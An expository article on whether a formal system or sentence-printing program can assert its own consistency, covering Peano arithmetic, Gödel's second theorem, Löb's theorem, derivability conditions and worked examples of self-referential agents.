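# Can a Formal Agent Assert Its Own Consistency? The Sentence Con(A), Gödel's Second Theorem and Löb's Theorem

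## What it means for a program to say that it is consistent

In logic, a set of sentences is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with fixed rules for deducing further sentences from them. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, states that a consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

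The theorem is best known for its consequences in the foundations of mathematics, but it also raises a puzzle about reasoners. A careful person who is asked whether their beliefs about numbers contradict one another will probably say no, and will not think this a bold claim. A formal system that proved the corresponding sentence about itself would be inconsistent. Gödel made a version of this point in a 1951 lecture, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, quotes at length. He argued that nobody can lay down a definite system of axioms and rules, claim to see with certainty that all of them are correct, and also claim that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical truth that cannot be derived from them.

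The puzzle has a gap, though, because a reasoner who produces sentences of arithmetic need not be a formal system. The theorems of a formal system include every consequence of its axioms, whereas a person or a computer program can assert something without asserting everything that follows from it. So it takes some work to find out whether the theorem applies to a program that prints sentences of arithmetic, including one stating that the program never contradicts itself.

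### Peano arithmetic and the coding of sentences

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, for the next number after a given one (the successor, written succ below), for addition, multiplication and equality, plus variables and the usual logical vocabulary. The axioms are short:

- Zero is not the successor of any number.
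- Numbers with the same successor are equal.
- x + 0 = x, and x + succ(y) = succ(x + y).
- x × 0 = 0, and x × succ(y) = (x × y) + x.
- Induction: if 0 has a property, and succ(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

The induction line is a template that gives one axiom for each property a formula of the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms. A program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them. A proof is a finite chain of steps from axioms. For example, with 1 as shorthand for succ(0) and 2 for succ(succ(0)), the addition axioms give succ(0) + succ(0) = succ(succ(0) + 0) = succ(succ(0)), or 1 + 1 = 2. Longer proofs establish most of what a first course in number theory contains, including that there is no largest prime.

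PA is a theory of numbers, but Gödel made it possible to express facts about sentences in PA by assigning each sentence a number. One way to do this is to assign a number to every symbol, say 1 to "0", 2 to "=" and 3 to "not", and use those numbers as exponents on successive primes. The sentence 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Its negation has four symbols and becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7¹ = 4200. Each number has only one prime factorization, so a sentence can be recovered from its code. Negating a sentence becomes an operation on numbers, which in this case takes 90 to 4200. *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that the details of the coding do not matter so long as it is effective, meaning that a program can carry it out.

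Proofs and programs also get codes, since proofs are finite lists of sentences and programs are finite texts. A relation is computable if a program can decide, case by case, whether it holds. The codes are useful because each computable relation has a formula of arithmetic for which PA proves every true instance and refutes every false one.

We can decide the relation "within n steps of its run, program A prints the sentence with code m" by running A for n steps, so arithmetic has a formula for it. Taking m to be the code of S and putting "there is an n such that" in front gives a sentence, Prints_A(S), which is true exactly when A at some point prints S. If A does print S, then PA proves Prints_A(S), since the run up to that point is a finite calculation. If A never prints S, then Prints_A(S) is false, but PA may be unable to refute it, because no finite part of the run shows that A will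 never print S. The same construction, applied to the relation "n codes a PA proof of the sentence with code m", gives Prov(S), the arithmetical sentence stating that PA proves S.

### How a program can refer to itself

To print a claim about program A, a program needs A's text, and this looks awkward when the program doing the printing is A. No program can contain a complete quotation of itself and anything else besides, since the quotation alone would be as long as the whole. But a program can contain instructions for rebuilding its own text. An English instruction shows the trick:

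> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries this out ends up writing the instruction itself, word for word.

The same idea lets a program make a claim about itself. Start with a template that has a blank in it:

> Let x be the text [blank]. Fill the blank in x with a quotation of x, and call the result t. Print the sentence "program t never prints both a sentence and its negation".

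Filling the template's blank with a quotation of the template, blank included, gives a complete program, A. When A runs, x is the template, so t is the template with its blank filled by a quotation of the template. This is A's own text, so the claim A prints is about A itself.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalizes this. For any computable procedure that takes a program text as one of its inputs, there is a program that behaves exactly as the procedure does on that program's own text. A similar construction, called the diagonal lemma, lets sentences refer to themselves. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. A program can therefore write down the claim that it is consistent, so any obstacle to its asserting that claim must lie elsewhere.

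### Programs and formal systems

*The Unprovability of Consistency* defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence (or, in terms better suited to programs, under deduction), which means that the set contains every sentence that follows from its members. A theory is axiomatizable if its members are exactly the sentences that follow from some decidable set of axioms. The theorems of PA form an axiomatizable theory.

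An agent here is just a program A that prints sentences of arithmetic one after another and never retracts one. Every formal system gives rise to such an agent. For PA, the program counts up through the numbers, checks whether each one codes a PA proof, and prints the last line of every proof it finds. It eventually prints every theorem of PA and nothing else, so for this program Prints_A(S) is equivalent to Prov(S).

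The converse fails because an agent's output need not be closed under deduction. A program that prints 0 = 0 and stops is an agent, but it never prints "0 = 0 or 0 = 1", which follows from 0 = 0. Less trivial programs might skip all sentences of a certain form, or print one sentence only after another has appeared.

We can always build a formal system from an agent's output by taking everything that follows from it. A trick due to the logician William Craig gives this system a decidable set of axioms. It replaces each sentence that A prints at step n with n copies of that sentence joined by "and". To check whether a candidate is an axiom, we count the copies and run A for that many steps to see whether it prints the sentence at the last one. But a contradiction may follow from A's output even if A never prints one, so the claim that A is consistent can be true when the claim that the system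 is consistent is false.

### The truth-telling game

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later became a leading figure in AI alignment, used a game to show why this distinction matters in a blog post called "Confronting Incompleteness". The player is a program that prints sentences of arithmetic, and the aim is to print as many true sentences as possible without ever printing a false one. The post was part of a series from about the end of 2011, which also included *Hazards for formal specifications*, published on his blog Ordinary Ideas on 15 December 2011.

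Counting sentences can't rank the players, because any serious player prints infinitely many. The natural ranking puts one player above another if the first prints everything the second prints and more. There is then no best player. Suppose A prints only truths, and use the diagonal lemma to form a sentence D equivalent to "A never prints D". If A printed D, D would be false, which contradicts the assumption that A prints only truths. So A never prints D, and D is true. A second program that prints D and everything A prints therefore ranks above A, and the same argument gives a truth that the second program never prints.

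This argument doesn't involve axioms or rules of inference. In *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the proof of the incompleteness theorem requires only that proofs be sound, meaning that they never establish falsehoods, and that a computer can check them. A player that finds its sentences by some ingenious or untidy method is still a program, so it still misses truths.

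A player can still do well even if it cannot play optimally. Printing the theorems of PA is a decent start. A better player adds Con(PA), the sentence saying that PA proves no contradiction, then the sentence saying that the enlarged system proves none, and so on. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes the same process for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who accepts that ZFC is sound can add its consistency as a new axiom, then the consistency of the resulting system, and can continue even after infinitely many rounds. Each of these systems, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

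Christiano's player goes for the missing sentence directly. He wrote Con(A) for the sentence "for no S does A print both S and not-S". Spelled out in the language of arithmetic it reads:

> For every S, it is not the case that Prints_A(S) and Prints_A(not-S).

Here S ranges over the codes of sentences, and "not-S" stands for the operation that took 90 to 4200 in the example above. Someone watching A will eventually find out if Con(A) is false, because a sentence and its negation will both have appeared, but watching can never establish that Con(A) is true.

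If A prints only true sentences, Con(A) is also true, because a sentence and its negation are never both true. A player that omits Con(A) therefore misses a point that it could apparently have scored. But by Gödel's second theorem, a player that prints Con(A) and everything that follows from it and PA will contradict itself, provided that PA can prove that the output is closed under deduction. Christiano concluded that a program that is good at the game prints a set of sentences that is not closed under deduction, and he suspected that most mathematicians would have guessed otherwise.

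The scope of the conclusion depends on what PA can prove about A. Some readers replied that a player could just as well adopt a stronger formal system. Christiano often reasoned about agents in terms of their beliefs, and he used the game to check the intuitions behind that habit against the incompleteness theorems. He was not recommending a particular way of building an agent.

### Five claims that go by the name of consistency

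Con(A) is one way of making precise the thought that A is consistent. At least five claims compete for the role, the last of them stronger than consistency in any usual sense:

- A never prints 0 = 1.
- A never prints both a sentence and its negation. This is Con(A).
- There is some sentence that A never prints.
- The sentences that A prints do not jointly entail a contradiction.
- Every sentence that A prints is true.

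Most of these differences matter little in a textbook. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives three definitions of a consistent theory: it never proves both a sentence and its negation, it does not prove a fixed absurdity, or there is some sentence it does not prove. The book notes that these definitions are equivalent in classical logic. The equivalence depends almost entirely on closure under deduction.

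Suppose that A's output is closed under deduction and includes the theorems of PA. If A prints 0 = 1, then Con(A) fails, because A also prints "not 0 = 1", a theorem of PA. If Con(A) fails, then A prints some S and also not-S, which together entail a contradiction. If the output entails a contradiction, then in classical logic it entails every sentence, and because the output is closed, A prints every sentence, including 0 = 1. So for this A, the following are equivalent: A does not print 0 = 1, Con(A) is true, there is a sentence A does not print, and A's output is jointly consistent.

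(PA matters in the first of those steps. Logic alone does not refute 0 = 1; that takes the axiom that zero is not a successor. The textbook chapter uses "not 0 = 0" as its absurdity, which logic can refute unaided.)

Printing only true sentences is a stronger condition than the other four senses of consistency, even for a closed output. It implies them because 0 = 1 is false, a sentence and its negation are never both true, and only truths follow from truths. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* accordingly remarks that an inconsistent system is also unsound. The converse fails because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: there are sentences that PA, if consistent, neither proves nor disproves. For any such sentence, either it or its negation is false. Adding the false one to PA as an axiom produces no contradiction, since PA cannot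 refute it. A program that prints all the theorems of the enlarged system is then consistent in the other four senses but prints a false sentence.

The four senses are also not equivalent for programs in general. Suppose a program prints only p, "if p then q", and not-q, then stops, where p is "91 is prime" and q is "91 has exactly two divisors". The program never prints 0 = 1, and it omits almost every sentence of arithmetic. No sentence on its list is the negation of another, so Con(A) is true. But the first two sentences imply q, which contradicts the third, so the output is jointly inconsistent. At least one of the three sentences must therefore be false, and here it is the first, since 91 = 7 × 13.

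Other small programs separate the claims in other ways:

| What the program prints | Never prints 0 = 1 | Con(A) | Leaves a sentence out | Jointly consistent | All true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p, "if p then q", not-q | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| only 0 = 0 and "not 0 = 0" | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| only 0 = 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| every sentence that does not begin with "not" | no | yes | yes | no | no |
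| every sentence | no | no | no | no | no |
| the theorems of PA, if PA's axioms are true | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The program that prints every sentence not beginning with "not" prints 0 = 1, 0 = 2 and many other false sentences. But it never prints a negation, so it never prints both a sentence and its negation, and Con(A) is true of it. Unlike joint consistency, Con(A) depends on how sentences are spelled.

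The following implications hold for every program A. If everything A prints is true, all the other claims hold. If A's output is jointly consistent, Con(A) is true. If Con(A) is true, there is some sentence A never prints, because a program that printed every sentence would print contradictory pairs. None of the converses holds for every program. The claim that A never prints some sentence is the weakest of the five, and Con(A) is not much stronger.

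Con(A) is also weaker than what people usually mean when they deny contradicting themselves. Someone who said that 91 is prime, that if it is prime it has exactly two divisors, and that it does not have exactly two divisors would be contradicting themselves, even though no remark is literally the negation of another. In a formal system, the missing sentence q, "91 has exactly two divisors", would also be a theorem, so the system would prove both q and its negation.

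The argument that four of the claims coincide used the fact that A's output is closed under deduction. Repeating the argument inside PA requires PA to prove this fact, and a program's output can be closed even though PA cannot prove that it is. Take a true sentence of the form "every number has property F", where a program can test any given number for F and PA does not prove the sentence; Gödel's proof of the first theorem supplies examples. Let A print the theorems of PA as before, but after each theorem let it test the next number for F and stop for good if the number fails. Every number passes, so A never stops, and it prints exactly the theorems of PA. But a program that stops has printed only finitely many sentences, and a finite list is never closed under deduction. So if PA could prove that A's output is closed, it could also prove that A never stops, and therefore that every number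 has F, which by assumption it cannot prove.

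## Why a formal system cannot prove its own consistency

The plain program that lists PA's theorems has no extra test built in, and PA can prove that the program's output is closed under deduction. The proof of Gödel's second theorem uses this fact and a few others like it.

Gödel only sketched the proof, which starts from a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, that proof could be checked within PA, so PA would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument uses no advanced mathematics, and Gödel claimed that it can be carried out within PA. In that case PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G", and the second half of that sentence is equivalent to G. So if PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

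The sketch leaves open whether PA can carry out the argument. Gödel labelled his paper "Part I", but as *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) recounts, the second part never appeared, and formalizing the whole argument inside the system is still hard even with modern proof software. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits the first detailed proof to a textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. As a shortcut, they listed a few properties of the formula Prov that are enough for the theorem. Martin Löb later replaced their list with a neater one.

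### The three derivability conditions

Let S → T abbreviate "if S then T". Löb's version of the derivability conditions requires the following for all sentences S and T:

- D1: if PA proves S, then PA proves Prov(S). Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
- D2: PA proves Prov(S → T) → (Prov(S) → Prov(T)). In other words, PA proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the rule that leads from S → T and S to T.
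- D3: PA proves Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S)). That is, PA proves that if S is provable, then it is provably provable.

Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, so D1 holds for the same reason that PA proves Prints_A(S) whenever A prints S. D2 holds because a proof of S → T followed by a proof of S becomes a proof of T once T is added as the last line, and PA can show that this always works. Proving D3 means carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which according to *The Unprovability of Consistency* takes about a dozen tedious pages.

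D1 does not imply that PA proves S → Prov(S) for every sentence S. If PA's theorems are true, PA can't prove all of these conditionals, because the conditional is false whenever S is true but unprovable. PA does prove it for every Σ1 sentence, which is a sentence of the form "there is an n such that ...", where a program can test each n. If some n passes the test, the calculation that shows this is itself a proof of the sentence. This property of PA is called provable Σ1-completeness. D3 is a special case, because Prov(S) is itself a Σ1 sentence ("there is an n that codes a proof of S").

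Formulas that don't express provability can also satisfy all three conditions. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the example "x is the code of a sentence" in an exercise. For this formula, Gödel's theorem shows only that PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not a sentence.

### The Henkin sentence and Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a counterpart to G, a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to Prov(H). H therefore amounts to the claim that H is provable, whereas G amounts to the claim that G is unprovable. A consistent PA cannot prove G, but there is no obvious contradiction in supposing either that PA proves H or that it does not, since H would be true in the first case and false in the second.

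Löb settled the question in 1955 by proving a more general result. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves Prov(S) → S, then PA proves S. Half of the equivalence that defines H is Prov(H) → H, so PA proves H, and the Henkin sentence is true.

Löb's theorem implies that PA proves Prov(S) → S only when it already proves S, in which case the conditional is trivial. This is surprising because the conditional states only that if PA proves S, then S is true, and one might expect PA to prove this for every S, including sentences it can neither prove nor refute. Together, these conditionals form PA's reflection schema, which expresses the soundness of PA's proofs.

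The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 91 is prime". Suppose it is true. Then what it states holds, and since we supposed the sentence true, 91 is prime. So if the sentence is true, 91 is prime. That is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore 91 is prime. The paradox does not arise in PA because the language of arithmetic has no formula for truth in arithmetic. It does have a formula for provability, and Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". The step from "S is provable" to "S" is no longer automatic, so the theorem has to assume it.

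Suppose, then, that PA proves Prov(S) → S. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence K that PA proves equivalent to Prov(K) → S. PA proves each line of the following:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | K is equivalent to (Prov(K) → S) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | K → (Prov(K) → S) | line 1 |
| 3 | Prov(K → (Prov(K) → S)) | line 2, D1 |
| 4 | Prov(K) → Prov(Prov(K) → S) | line 3, D2 |
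| 5 | Prov(K) → (Prov(Prov(K)) → Prov(S)) | line 4, D2 |
| 6 | Prov(K) → Prov(Prov(K)) | D3 |
| 7 | Prov(K) → Prov(S) | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Prov(S) → S | assumption |
| 9 | Prov(K) → S | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | K | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | Prov(K) | line 10, D1 |
| 12 | S | lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for any S, and the assumption is first used at line 8. The proof uses closure under deduction in two ways. The step from lines 9 and 11 to line 12 requires that PA prove whatever follows from its theorems. The step from line 3 to line 5 requires that PA also prove that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, which is D2.

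### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second theorem follows quickly from Löb's theorem. Let Con(PA) be the sentence "not Prov(0 = 1)", and suppose PA proves it. A conditional with a false first part is true, so PA also proves Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves 0 = 1. So if PA proves Con(PA), PA is inconsistent. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the theorem this way. The argument also works for any system with a decidable set of axioms that includes PA's, because provability in such a system satisfies the same three conditions.

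PA can prove this result about itself. It first needs a version of Löb's theorem stated inside arithmetic:

> Prov(Prov(S) → S) → Prov(S)

Call this sentence X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X if it proves Prov(X) → X. To prove this implication in PA, suppose that X is provable and that Prov(S) → S is provable. By D3, it is provable that Prov(S) → S is provable. From this and the provability of X, it follows by D2 that Prov(S) is provable. Since Prov(S) → S is also provable, it follows by D2 again that S is provable, as required.

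If we take S to be 0 = 1, the sentence X becomes, in effect, "if PA proves that it is consistent, then PA is inconsistent". *Löb's theorem*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, derives incompleteness from this form of the theorem. Robert Solovay showed that the three conditions together with X yield every general law about Prov that PA can prove, provided PA proves no false Σ1 sentences.

Anyway, a proof of Con(PA) in PA would not have reassured someone who doubted PA's consistency, since an inconsistent PA would prove Con(PA) too. The theorem did more damage to Hilbert's plan to prove the consistency of strong systems, such as set theory, in a much weaker system that treats proofs as finite strings of symbols. If set theory can't prove its own consistency, no weaker part of it can prove set theory consistent either.

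A consistent system can, however, prove that it is inconsistent. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson gives the standard example: PA with the added axiom not-Con(PA), which he calls the "self-hating theory". If a contradiction followed from these axioms, PA would prove Con(PA), so the theory is consistent if PA is. Yet it proves, falsely, that a contradiction follows from PA's axioms, and hence from its own.

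### A theory that asserts its own consistency

We can add Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, but the resulting theory does not assert its own consistency, since Con(PA) is only about PA. We might instead try to define a theory as PA plus the statement that this very theory is consistent.

The definition is legitimate, though it looks circular. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that lists the axioms of PA and also the sentence "the axioms listed by program t are consistent", where t is the program's own text. Equivalently, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that PA proves equivalent to "PA with C as an added axiom is consistent". Let T be PA with C added. One of Aaronson's readers asked what it could mean for a system to assert its consistency as an axiom, since consistency depends on the axioms. Aaronson replied that the assertion need not be true. A system with 0 = 1 among its axioms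 also proves its own consistency.

T's assertion that it is consistent is false. T contains PA and has a decidable set of axioms, so Gödel's second theorem applies to it. Since T proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

Adding C to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves not-C, and PA can prove this equivalence. So C is equivalent in PA to "PA does not prove not-C". Negating both sides makes not-C equivalent to Prov(not-C), so not-C is a Henkin sentence, and PA proves it by Löb's theorem. The contradiction in T therefore comes from adding C, which PA already refutes, rather than from PA's own axioms.

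The same problem arises for a decision-maker that acts only when it can prove that an action is good. Suppose its proofs may assume that its current system of reasoning, including this assumption, is consistent. It then works in T, which is inconsistent, so it can prove that any action is good. A more careful rule is to act when PA proves "if PA is consistent, this action is good". This amounts to working in PA plus Con(PA), which is consistent if PA's axioms are true. But the assumption now covers only PA, while the agent acts on the conclusions of the stronger system PA plus Con(PA).

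Aaronson describes a program, based on work that Alan Turing published in 1939, that asserts its own consistency only under a condition. Let F be a system like PA (with finitely many axioms, for simplicity), and let M be any machine. Define F₀ as F, F₁ as F₀ plus Con(F₀), F₂ as F₁ plus Con(F₁), and so on. The program P produces the axioms of a theory F_P as follows:

1. Output the axioms of F.
2. For t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, run M for t steps. If M has halted by then, output Con(F_P). Otherwise output Con(F_t).

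If M runs forever, P only adds axioms stating that F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on are consistent, and these are all true if F's axioms are. If M halts, P adds the statement that F_P is consistent, which makes F_P inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in F, so F proves that if F_P is consistent, M runs forever. The theory F_P plus Con(F_P) therefore proves that M runs forever.

Turing had asked whether repeatedly adding consistency statements would eventually prove, for each machine that runs forever, that it does. The program shows that it would, but Aaronson warns that this answer is disappointing, because the information about M comes from how P lists the axioms. Another reader suggested that when M halts, P could output a plain falsehood instead of Con(F_P). Aaronson agreed that this would work just as well. Taking Con(F_P) as an axiom of F_P makes F_P inconsistent, just as taking 0 = 1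 would. Aaronson guessed that Turing had wanted P to output only consistency statements.

The example also shows that a consistency sentence depends on how we describe a system. If M runs forever, P's axioms are exactly those of F together with Con(F₀), Con(F₁) and so on, and a simpler program could list them without mentioning M. The sentence stating that P's axioms are consistent implies that M never halts, but the corresponding sentence about the simpler program doesn't necessarily imply this.

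### Different sentences for consistency

So far, "PA is consistent" has meant that PA does not prove 0 = 1. Hilbert and Bernays instead used the counterpart of Con(A), that PA never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel used a third version, that there is some sentence the system does not prove.

PA proves the three consistency sentences equivalent when they use the ordinary formula Prov. Other formulas are also provability predicates of PA, which Kurahashi defines as formulas that PA proves of a sentence exactly when that sentence is a theorem. Every such formula satisfies D1, but some fail D2 or D3, and for these PA may not prove the three sentences equivalent. Kurahashi (2025) concludes in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* that the second theorem is "not a single theorem, but a collection of several theorems".

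A predicate due to Andrzej Mostowski is a simple example. It counts S as provable if PA proves S and S is not the sentence "not 0 = 0". If PA is consistent, this exception does not change which sentences count as provable. But PA can trivially prove that "not 0 = 0" is not provable in Mostowski's sense, which is the form of consistency that names one absurd sentence. D2 fails for this predicate because PA cannot rule out that S and S → "not 0 = 0" are both provable, in which case the predicate would still exclude the conclusion. Kurahashi shows that even for this predicate, PA cannot prove the Hilbert–Bernays form of consistency, which says that no S is provable along with its negation.

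The reason is a theorem published by Robert Jeroslow in 1973. For the Hilbert–Bernays form, he found that D2 is unnecessary if we strengthen D3 somewhat. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) describes the result as a trade of one condition for a slightly stronger version of another. Kurahashi gives a short proof that uses provable Σ1-completeness. Let Prov* be a Σ1 provability predicate for which PA proves S → Prov*(S) whenever S is a Σ1 sentence. The diagonal lemma supplies a Σ1 sentence J that PA proves equivalent to Prov*(not-J). PA then proves two things about J:

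- J → Prov*(J), because J is a Σ1 sentence.
- J → Prov*(not-J), by the choice of J.

So PA proves that if J is true, then J and not-J are both provable. If PA also proved that no sentence is provable together with its negation, it would prove not-J. By D1, it would then prove Prov*(not-J), which is equivalent to J, so PA would be inconsistent. The argument never uses the claim that provability is closed under modus ponens.

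Some condition beyond D1 is necessary, though. Toshiyasu Arai constructed one predicate that satisfies D1 and D2, and another that satisfies D1 and D3, and PA proves the Hilbert–Bernays form for both. His predicates count a proof of S only if no proof of not-S comes first. Kurahashi shows that D2 can be weakened for Σ1 predicates that satisfy D1 and D3. It is enough that whenever PA proves two sentences equivalent, it also proves that one is provable if and only if the other is. By this condition, Prov*(G) implies Prov*(not-Prov*(G)), where G is now the Gödel sentence for Prov*. By D3, Prov*(G) also implies Prov*(Prov*(G)). So if G is provable, a sentence and its negation both are. PA therefore cannot prove that no such pair exists, because it would then prove G. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, chart which combinations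 of conditions permit a proof of consistency, and some cases are still open.

Gödel's original form is the hardest of the three to block. Kurahashi constructs a predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3, and for which PA nevertheless proves that some sentence is not provable. The predicate goes through the numbers that code PA proofs and accepts each sentence proved, unless a proof of "not 0 = 0" turns up. If one turns up at number z, the predicate accepts only sentences up to a level of complexity fixed by z, where complexity measures how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. PA proves that some sentence is left out in either case, because the predicate rejects "not 0 = 0" if it has no proof, and rejects all sufficiently complex sentences if it has one. For any particular sentence, PA also proves that no proof of "not 0 = 0" turns up early enough to exclude it, so the predicate agrees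 with Prov on each sentence and inherits the three conditions. Blocking Gödel's form therefore takes more than a separate proof in PA of D2 for each pair of sentences. It is enough if PA proves the single statement that D2 holds for all sentences, and also that every theorem of pure logic is provable.

### Premises that a printing program may fail to meet

To apply these proofs to an agent A, we replace "PA proves S" with "A prints S", and Prov(S) with Prints_A(S). The proof of Löb's theorem then goes through under four premises:

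- A prints every theorem of PA. This also takes care of D1, since PA proves Prints_A(S) whenever A prints S.
- A's output is in fact closed under deduction.
- PA proves that A's output is closed under modus ponens, the counterpart of D2.
- For each S, PA proves that if A prints S, then A also prints Prints_A(S), the counterpart of D3.

A program can fail any of these. For example, if it compares each new sentence with its earlier output, PA may be unable to prove either of the last two.

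An agent that fails the third premise can still contradict itself if it prints Con(A), because Con(A) has the Hilbert–Bernays form and Jeroslow's argument does not need D2. Let J now be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to Prints_A(not-J), and suppose PA proves that A prints J if J is true. PA then proves Con(A) → not-J. If A prints the theorems of PA, Con(A) and the consequence not-J, then J is true. By the counterpart of D1, PA also proves J, so A prints J and contradicts itself. For A to print PA's theorems and Con(A) without contradicting itself, either A must never print not-J or PA must be unable to prove that A prints J if J is true.

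## When adding the claim works and when it defeats itself

Christiano held that a player of his game can print Con(A) but cannot then print everything that follows from it. He did not specify such a program, and the details matter because changing a program's text also changes the sentence Con(A) that describes it. The three short programs below show what can happen. They are worked examples, not published constructions, and their derivations need only the definition of Con(A) and the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

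All three build on the program that lists the theorems of PA and use the recursion theorem to refer to their own text. Con(A) begins with "for every", so it is not the negation of any sentence. Therefore only not-Con(A) can form a contradictory pair with it, which keeps the case analysis short.

### The adding agent

The adding agent prints Con(A) and then the theorems of PA, one after another. It has no instruction to check anything or to leave anything out. PA can prove the following description of it, since the description only restates the program:

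> A prints S if and only if PA proves S or S is Con(A).

Suppose A contradicts itself by printing both a sentence S and not-S. If both are theorems of PA, then PA is inconsistent. Otherwise one of them is Con(A). Con(A) is not a negation, so it must be S, and the other sentence is not-Con(A). A prints not-Con(A) only if PA proves it. So A contradicts itself only if PA is inconsistent or PA proves not-Con(A).

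We can drop the first alternative, because an inconsistent PA proves every sentence, including not-Con(A). Conversely, if PA proves not-Con(A), then A prints it alongside Con(A) and contradicts itself. This gives:

> not-Con(A) if and only if Prov(not-Con(A)).

The argument is elementary enough to formalize in PA, so PA proves this equivalence. That makes not-Con(A) a Henkin sentence, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent prints every theorem of PA, so it eventually prints not-Con(A). It also prints Con(A), so it contradicts itself and its claim of consistency is false.

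By the equivalence, PA plus Con(A) proves its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem then implies that PA plus Con(A) is inconsistent, so PA refutes Con(A). This rules out an outcome that the equivalence alone seems to allow, in which PA never refutes Con(A), no contradictory pair appears, and the claim is true. The theorem ruled out the same outcome for the self-asserting theory T.

The failure is more surprising here than it was for T. T contained everything that follows from its added axiom C, but the adding agent derives nothing from Con(A). It prints that sentence and otherwise lists the theorems of PA, as the plain program does, and one of those theorems contradicts Con(A).

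If PA's axioms are true, Con(A) is the only false sentence the adding agent ever prints, and Con(A) and not-Con(A) are its only contradictory pair. The agent eventually prints both, but only because PA has a proof of not-Con(A) that does not depend on observing the run. A record of the run up to the point where both have appeared gives a second proof of not-Con(A), by direct calculation.

### The exempting agent

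An obvious repair is to forbid the sentence that caused the trouble, not-Con(A). The exempting agent prints Con(A) and the theorems of PA, but skips not-Con(A) even if it finds a proof of it. Con(A) is now about this new program, including the exemption, so we have to work out again what it means.

Suppose the exempting agent prints S and not-S. S cannot be Con(A), because the agent never prints the negation of Con(A). Nor can not-S be Con(A), which is not a negation. So S and not-S are both theorems of PA, and PA is inconsistent. In the other direction, an inconsistent PA proves both 0 = 0 and "not 0 = 0". The agent has no instruction to skip either of them, so it prints both. PA can carry out this argument as well, so it proves:

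> Con(A) if and only if Con(PA).

Con(A) is therefore true if PA is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent PA does not prove it. In the truth-telling game, the exempting agent scores a point that listing only PA's theorems would not.

The exemption matters only if PA proves not-Con(A). By the equivalence, PA would then prove that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, which is false if PA is consistent. So if PA proves no false existence claims of this kind, it never proves not-Con(A), and the agent never has to skip that sentence. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) states the general fact that if a theory is 1-consistent and does not prove S, then it does not prove "S is provable" either. Here S is 0 = 1, and for a theory like PA, being 1-consistent amounts to proving no false Σ1 sentences.

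So the exempting agent and the adding agent each print every theorem of PA plus one more sentence. One succeeds and the other fails because of an instruction that never takes effect. The instruction matters because PA cannot prove that it never takes effect. Such a proof would have to show that PA doesn't prove not-Con(A), and any proof that PA doesn't prove some sentence is also a proof that PA is consistent.

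Even Con(A) is too weak to show that the exemption has no effect. That would require the consistency of the theory PA + Con(PA), a stronger claim than the consistency of PA. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) points out that a theory T does not prove "if T is consistent, then T + Con(T) is consistent".

Another program can also print the same sentences as the exempting agent without having its exemption. Let E be the exempting agent, and let F be a program that prints the theorems of PA and the fixed sentence Con(E). If PA proves no false existence claims, E and F print the same sentences. But F contradicts itself if and only if PA proves not-Con(E), so PA proves that Con(F) is equivalent to the consistency of the theory PA + Con(PA), while Con(E) is equivalent only to the consistency of PA. F prints Con(E) but never Con(F), although both are true.

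### When the precaution is needed

The exemption would apply if the agent listed the theorems of a less trustworthy system. Let U be PA plus not-Con(PA), the theory that Aaronson calls self-hating. U is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) uses this theory to show that adding a true consistency statement can produce a contradiction. U plus Con(U) is inconsistent because U already proves not-Con(U), while U plus the false statement not-Con(U) is consistent by Gödel's second theorem.

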